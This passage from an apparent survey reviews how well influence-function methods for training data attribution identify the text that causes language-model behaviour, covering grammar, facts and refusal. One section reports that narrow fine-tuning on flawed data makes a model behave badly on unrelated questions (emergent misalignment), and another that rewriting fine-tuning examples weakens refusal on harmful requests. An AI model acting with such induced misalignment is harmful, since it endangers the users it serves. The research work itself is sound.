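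Pretraining a language model is a harder test because it takes many more steps than a typical fine-tuning run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic consisted of single operations and problems that multiply before adding, and the researchers tested the models on problems that add before multiplying.

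For the smaller model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the calculation moved backward through 30,518 steps. At that rate, a number that starts at 1 exceeds the largest value in standard 32-bit arithmetic after about 18,000 to 22,000 steps. By the end, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

Limiting the size of the derivative during the backward pass made every score finite, but the scores were still inaccurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each value came from only 12 retrained models, so neither is precise, but they are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect LDS that MAGIC achieved elsewhere.

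Short stretches of the same kind of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of the larger model, attributed only the next 100 steps, and retrained from the same checkpoints without some of the data. The LDS was at least 0.86 in all four stretches and at least 0.99 in three. A plain inner product of gradients at one checkpoint scored near zero on the same test. For the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when a stretch was extended to 400 steps. The longer stretches also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause.

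Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlation between the old and new scores for the same blocks of text was at most 0.09. If the correlation between seeds were 0.09, scores would have to be averaged over about 40 runs to reach a correlation of 0.8 with the average from another 40. MAGIC's scores can therefore be accurate for a particular model and still be a poor guide to which blocks of data to use in the next training run.

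Patterns across types of data were more consistent between runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the 5% most helpful blocks as in the full training data. They were equally overrepresented among the 5% most harmful blocks, so these scores do not show whether a type of data helps overall.

To find out, Lee and colleagues removed each type in turn and trained for eight more epochs from a checkpoint at which the larger model solved 17 of the 200 test problems. Without worked examples, the model solved none after this training. With the same number of randomly chosen blocks removed, it solved 148. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

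## Tests on language models

Few studies of language models check influence scores by retraining. Researchers have more often read the highest-scoring passages and judged whether they fit the query. Reading can show that a passage contains the relevant fact, pattern or behavior, but not that it has a causal effect, meaning that the model would behave differently if it had trained without the passage. A relevant passage can have no measurable effect, for instance because thousands of other passages contain the same fact. Someone who wants to change a model also needs to know that editing high-scoring text moves the behavior in the chosen direction.

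### Early comparisons with keyword search

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models and read the top-ranked passages. Sindlinger and colleagues summarize the result as a signal that follows surface features more than meaning. But according to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Grosse and colleagues also found that influential text for larger models tends to share fewer words with the query.

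Facts allow a stricter test of relevance, because a passage either states a fact or does not. The usual competitor is BM25, a search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Sindlinger and colleagues review three such comparisons:

- Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on sentences stating facts it did not yet know. BM25 was better than TracIn at finding the sentences behind an answer.
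- Chang and colleagues (2025) tested TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients after a curvature correction, on pretraining data. It trailed BM25 at finding passages that state a fact.
- Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a factual answer were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Ruis and colleagues also studied reasoning and concluded that it draws on procedural knowledge in the pretraining text, meaning knowledge of how to carry out a task.

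When a passage that states a fact gets a low score, the score may be wrong, or the model may have learned the fact from other text, such as passages that mention the two names in the fact together without stating how they are related. Retrieval tests on ordinary pretraining data cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows which passages the model learned the fact from.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025) also raised doubts about the causal effect and usefulness of influence scores. Luo and colleagues cite it for the finding that deleting or upweighting high-scoring examples often has little more effect than deleting or upweighting random ones. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues cite it in *Concept Influence* (2026) for the finding that large scores coincided with negligible changes in behavior.

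### Removing a pattern and looking for it

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test in which they knew, at least approximately, where the model had learned something:

1. Choose a grammatical pattern or a set of facts, and collect every sentence in the corpus that contains it.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences, starting from the same initial weights.
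3. Test both models on sentences that differ only in the pattern, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect "The boy hurt herself". Keep the pairs for which only the model trained on everything prefers the correct sentence.
4. For each remaining pair, score the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. Count how many of the top ten belong to the collected set.

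The corpus consisted of public-domain and openly licensed English text. The models had the GPT-2 design, with 125 million parameters for the smaller corpora and 356 million for the largest. Besides reflexives such as "himself", the patterns were:

- "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" (incorrectly, "There are all cars");
- questions such as "Which girls ran?" (incorrectly, "Which ran girls?"), which the researchers call wh-islands;
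- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation nearby.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the test pairs, first with the pattern in the training data and then without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training tokens | Reflexives | Polarity items | "There" with quantifier | Wh-islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 58.1% → 61.7% | 34.0% → 18.0% | 91.7% → 68.5% | 21.8% → 12.6% |
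| 130 million | 59.6% → 56.9% | 41.0% → 26.0% | 97.1% → 87.5% | 22.0% → 19.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 74.7% → 30.5% | 73.0% → 46.0% | 98.1% → 93.4% | 39.3% → 27.8% |
| 5.6 billion | 75.0% → 49.9% | 86.0% → 54.0% | 98.1% → 91.3% | 58.7% → 44.5% |

These differences measure the causal effect of the collected sentences as a group, without using influence scores. The effect is large for reflexives and polarity items in the two larger corpora. For "there" with a quantifier, accuracy stays above 90%, partly because the second model was still trained on many relevant sentences. The filter caught only 78% of such sentences in a hand-checked sample.

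The next table shows the share of each method's top ten sentences that came from the collected text, using the largest corpus. All three methods used compressed gradients scaled to the same length.

| Pattern | Pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There" with quantifier | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
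| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns. Gradient similarity did worst on three of them, but on wh-islands it recovered more than twice as much as TrackStar.

BM25 recovered reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on the other two patterns. The test's design made the perfect score almost certain. The researchers had collected the reflexive sentences by searching for reflexive pronouns, and BM25 is also a keyword search. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, so the difference between their BM25 scores depends on that word.

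The choice of pairs also affects the results. Summing log-probabilities favors shorter sentences, so Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the selection using the average log-probability per token. K-FAC's share rose from 30.3% to 46.2% for reflexives and fell from 50.9% to 27.5% for polarity items, although only eight polarity pairs remained. The order of the methods did not change.

Someone using influence scores usually has one output to explain and no matching incorrect sentence whose score can be subtracted. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there" with a quantifier and for wh-islands, but recovered much less for reflexives and polarity items. The table's figures for those last two patterns are therefore optimistic if the aim is to explain a single piece of generated text.

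#### Facts

Sindlinger and colleagues represented facts as statements linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three phrasings, and they considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They then removed all those sentences, and also removed sentences that mentioned just one of the entities unless that entity was very common.

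Influence scores recovered fewer sentences here. At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities in the openly licensed corpus, and at most 26% did in a separate model's Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. Both did far better than random selection would, since the sentences removed for all the facts made up only 0.6% of the first corpus and 1.2% of the second.

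Removal had a small effect, which weakens the test. With Wikipedia, the share of supported facts the model knew fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model lost 261 facts but also gained 158 that the full model had wrong. The researchers attribute gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, without sentences about Warsaw, the model can correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance differences between training runs could also produce gains, along with a similar number of losses. If so, up to about 60% of the 261 losses may have little to do with the removed text, and low recovery for those facts would not be evidence against the scores.

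#### Scale

More training data made only a modest difference to recovery for most patterns, but recovery of reflexives was highest with the smallest corpora. K-FAC's top results included 7,279 sentences with reflexives when the corpus had 68 million tokens, and 4,448 when it had 5.6 billion.

The smallest model, however, had barely learned reflexives, and removing them from its training data raised its accuracy slightly. Its high-scoring text was thus relevant but had no visible benefit. At 5.6 billion tokens, removal lowered accuracy by 25 points, yet fewer of the highest-scoring sentences contained a reflexive. Counting relevant sentences can therefore be a misleading way to judge whether the scores identify causes.

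In the largest model, recovery was generally better for pairs it had learned from the removed text than for other pairs, which suggests some connection with learning. The difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands. All these comparisons use only one random seed per corpus size.

### The other high-scoring sentences

Most of the remaining top-ranked sentences for grammar had part of the pattern. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself", because in both the pronoun agrees with the subject. For polarity items, Sindlinger and colleagues found sentences with a negation but no polarity item, and sentences with a polarity item but no negation. For reflexives, larger models retrieved more of these related structures, so part of the decline in recovery may occur because a broader range of sentences is relevant to larger models.

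Even so, the sentences that did contain the pattern usually contained the same word as the query. In the largest model, 96% of the recovered sentences for reflexives and 79% of those for polarity items shared the query's word. A query with "anymore" sometimes retrieved sentences with "ever" or "at all", but a query with "himself" rarely retrieved sentences with "themselves". This fits the earlier finding that scores follow surface features, although a model may learn each word mostly from examples of that word.

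For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, compared with 19% that mentioned both. Some of the one-entity sentences could matter for learning, because frequent mentions of an answer make it more likely in general. Others look like an artifact of scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A smaller share used the right relation with the wrong entity, such as "capital of" in a sentence about Germany.

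Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove these other sentences and retrain, so their causal effect remained unknown.

### Removing indirect evidence for grammar

Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical patterns with models of 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then removed those 60,000 sentences and trained a new model with the same initial weights and data order.

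The scores needed a differentiable target, and accuracy is not one, since it jumps when a model changes its preference. The researchers instead used the margin m, the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and the loss

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

The gradient of this loss weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the model has no preference and about 0.05 when m is 3. A training sentence's high score therefore comes mainly from its effect on pairs the model gets wrong or barely gets right. The researchers computed the scores from up to 500 pairs per pattern and used the rest to test the retrained models.

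Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns and all five sets of initial weights. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing evidence selected for another pattern.

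This is direct evidence that influence scores can select text with a causal effect on a language model. The test removed large groups of sentences rather than single ones, and it does not show that the size of a score predicts the size of the drop. The test pairs came from the same templates as the pairs used to compute the scores, so some of the drop may be specific to those templates rather than reflect the grammar in general.

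Keyword matching did not explain the result. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25, a keyword search method, ranked highest did less damage than removing the influential ones. The influential sentences had BM25 scores only 15% to 33% higher than the random ones, and about half as high as the BM25 selection. Structure distinguished them more clearly. For 11 patterns, Dai and colleagues could measure what share of the filter's structural conditions a sentence met. The influential sentences met them at 1.3 to 62 times the random rate, with a median of 4.7. One test checked whether "themselves" agrees with a subject that contains a relative clause. An influential sentence for that test, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," has the reflexive and a subject but no relative clause.

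Direct examples, meaning sentences that contain the full pattern, made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. That is much lower than the recovery rates in the top ten above, but ten of the 15 patterns had fewer than 60,000 direct examples in the whole corpus. For the other five, removing 60,000 random direct examples did less damage than removing the influential indirect ones. This comparison favors the indirect examples, because only they were chosen for their influence.

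Accuracy generally dropped most on patterns that the models had not learned well, such as one with an original accuracy of 55%. But the models scored 82% on a pattern involving "only", and removing the indirect evidence lowered that score by 42 points more than removing random data did. A good benchmark score can thus depend on a small part of the training data. The experiments required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 hours on graphics processors.

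### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

A causal effect on accuracy does not guarantee a practical way to change a model. Luo and colleagues could reliably change how often models declined unanswerable questions by rewriting influential fine-tuning examples, but not by deleting or upweighting them. They selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest influence scores, which should encourage declining, and the 2.5% with the lowest, which should discourage it.

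The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after the researchers rewrote the selected responses to decline.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
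| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking worked better than rewriting random examples in all four models, so the scores were useful for choosing what to rewrite. In three of the models, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples worked better than rewriting the highest-scoring ones. A possible explanation is that the original responses in the lowest-scoring examples answered questions the model should have declined, so rewriting them both removed a bad example and added a good one. An approximate calculation supports this explanation. When the researchers kept the model and its curvature fixed and replaced only the response, the lowest-scoring examples had the largest predicted shift, and their influence changed sign.

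The models trained on the rewritten examples also declined more questions that they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were correct fell from 77% to 71% or 68%, depending on which examples the researchers rewrote.

Reweighting was unreliable, as the results for harmful requests show. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-7B and measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a higher score means safer behavior. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

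| Change to the selected examples | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to strengthen refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to weaken refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the lowest-scoring ones made it slightly safer. Both effects were the opposite of what was expected, but they were small enough that training noise could explain them. Rewriting examples to weaken refusal had a far larger effect, especially when the highest-scoring examples were rewritten. But on another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples reduced safety almost as much, with a score of 0.346 compared with 0.334 for the highest-scoring examples. Rewriting examples to strengthen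 refusal also halved the score on XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The effects of deletion may be predictable even where deletion gives weak results. MAGIC predicted almost perfectly how removing 1% of the fine-tuning data would change losses in one run of Gemma-2B, but losses can change slightly without changing whether a model declines a request. The remaining 97.5% of the examples may also teach nearly the same behavior, and if so, even a perfect ranking would give a developer little control through deletion. Varying the weight did not help Luo and colleagues either, because stronger weights did not consistently produce stronger effects.

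Rosser and Lee reached a similar conclusion in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They tried to change several habits of OLMo models by removing the fine-tuning examples that displayed them. Filtering hardly affected most of these habits, which included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. The removed examples were relevant by design, so relevance alone did not make removing them effective.

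The bold-formatting result is disputed. A reader of Rosser and Lee tried a quick replication and found that removing the bold from the right examples did help. The reader also could not reproduce the original difference between the models before and after fine-tuning, possibly because the test questions differed.

### Scoring against an internal concept

The choice of target may be part of the problem. The loss on one response depends on its topic and wording as well as on the behavior of interest. Kowal and colleagues replace this loss with a concept's strength inside the model. They represent the concept by a direction v in the activations a(x) of one layer, found for example by comparing responses with and without a trait. The influence of a training example z on the concept is then

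−∇(vᵀa(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where x is a test input and both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters.

In one case, the query was a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence scores ranked training text about legal terms, tax relief and dining highly, while concept scores did so for text about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. The latter topics are closer to the trait, which the researchers call "evil", but similar topics show only that the text is relevant.

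To test whether high-scoring examples cause a trait, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half the examples in each contained one kind of flaw: bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes or objectionable opinions. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Another language model rated the responses for the trait from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining lowered the rating substantially, and concept scores worked better than ordinary influence on every dataset. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a higher rating than training on all of them. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a rating of about 1, and training on the selected examples gave a rating about ten times as high.

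Filtering worked here even though it had failed elsewhere. The researchers had put the harmful material into half of each dataset, so removing a large selection of examples could remove much of what caused the harmful behavior. In ordinary fine-tuning data, a behavior may come from many more examples, or from pretraining.

Much simpler scores were often competitive. One of them, the vector filter, is vᵀa(z), the strength of the concept in the training example itself. It needs no gradients or curvature. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence and 1,170 for concept influence, not counting the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which have little visible connection with the trait.

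The vector filter did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on everything raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its trait rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with a trait rating of 0.8. The result is useful for choosing data, but it gives no reason to prefer influence functions for the task. The differences between methods were also small, because training on everything raised the trait rating by less than two points on a 100-point scale.

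### Agreement between attribution methods

A developer's choice of method would matter little if different methods ranked training examples in nearly the same order. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five fine-tuning tasks. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text encoders, and shared words. For each of the 35 combinations of model and task, they compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents.

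Rank correlations between families were consistently low across models. Methods from different families therefore cannot all estimate the same causal effect well, although each may find text that is relevant in a different sense. Schoenegger and Roth read the nearest neighbors of selected documents and found that BM25 often matched repeated phrases in the instructions. Gradients and text encoders more often grouped examples with similar structure, such as step-by-step solutions or refusals.

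Another test measured how accurately one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for pairs of methods from the same family. For pairs from different families, it exceeded 0.65 only when one method was based on shared words and the other on a text encoder.

Plain gradient similarity and the version with an inverse Hessian had almost no rank correlation on average, but one predicted the other's pairwise comparisons with high accuracy. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about individual comparisons despite disagreement about the whole ranking. The result could also come from their prediction model, which receives only the difference between two scores and fits a separate weight for each query. A negative weight reverses the ranking. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds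 to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5, so an average near zero suggests that the rankings agree for some queries and are reversed for others. In that case, a developer could not safely use gradient similarity to select examples for the more computationally intensive method without first checking the direction for each query.
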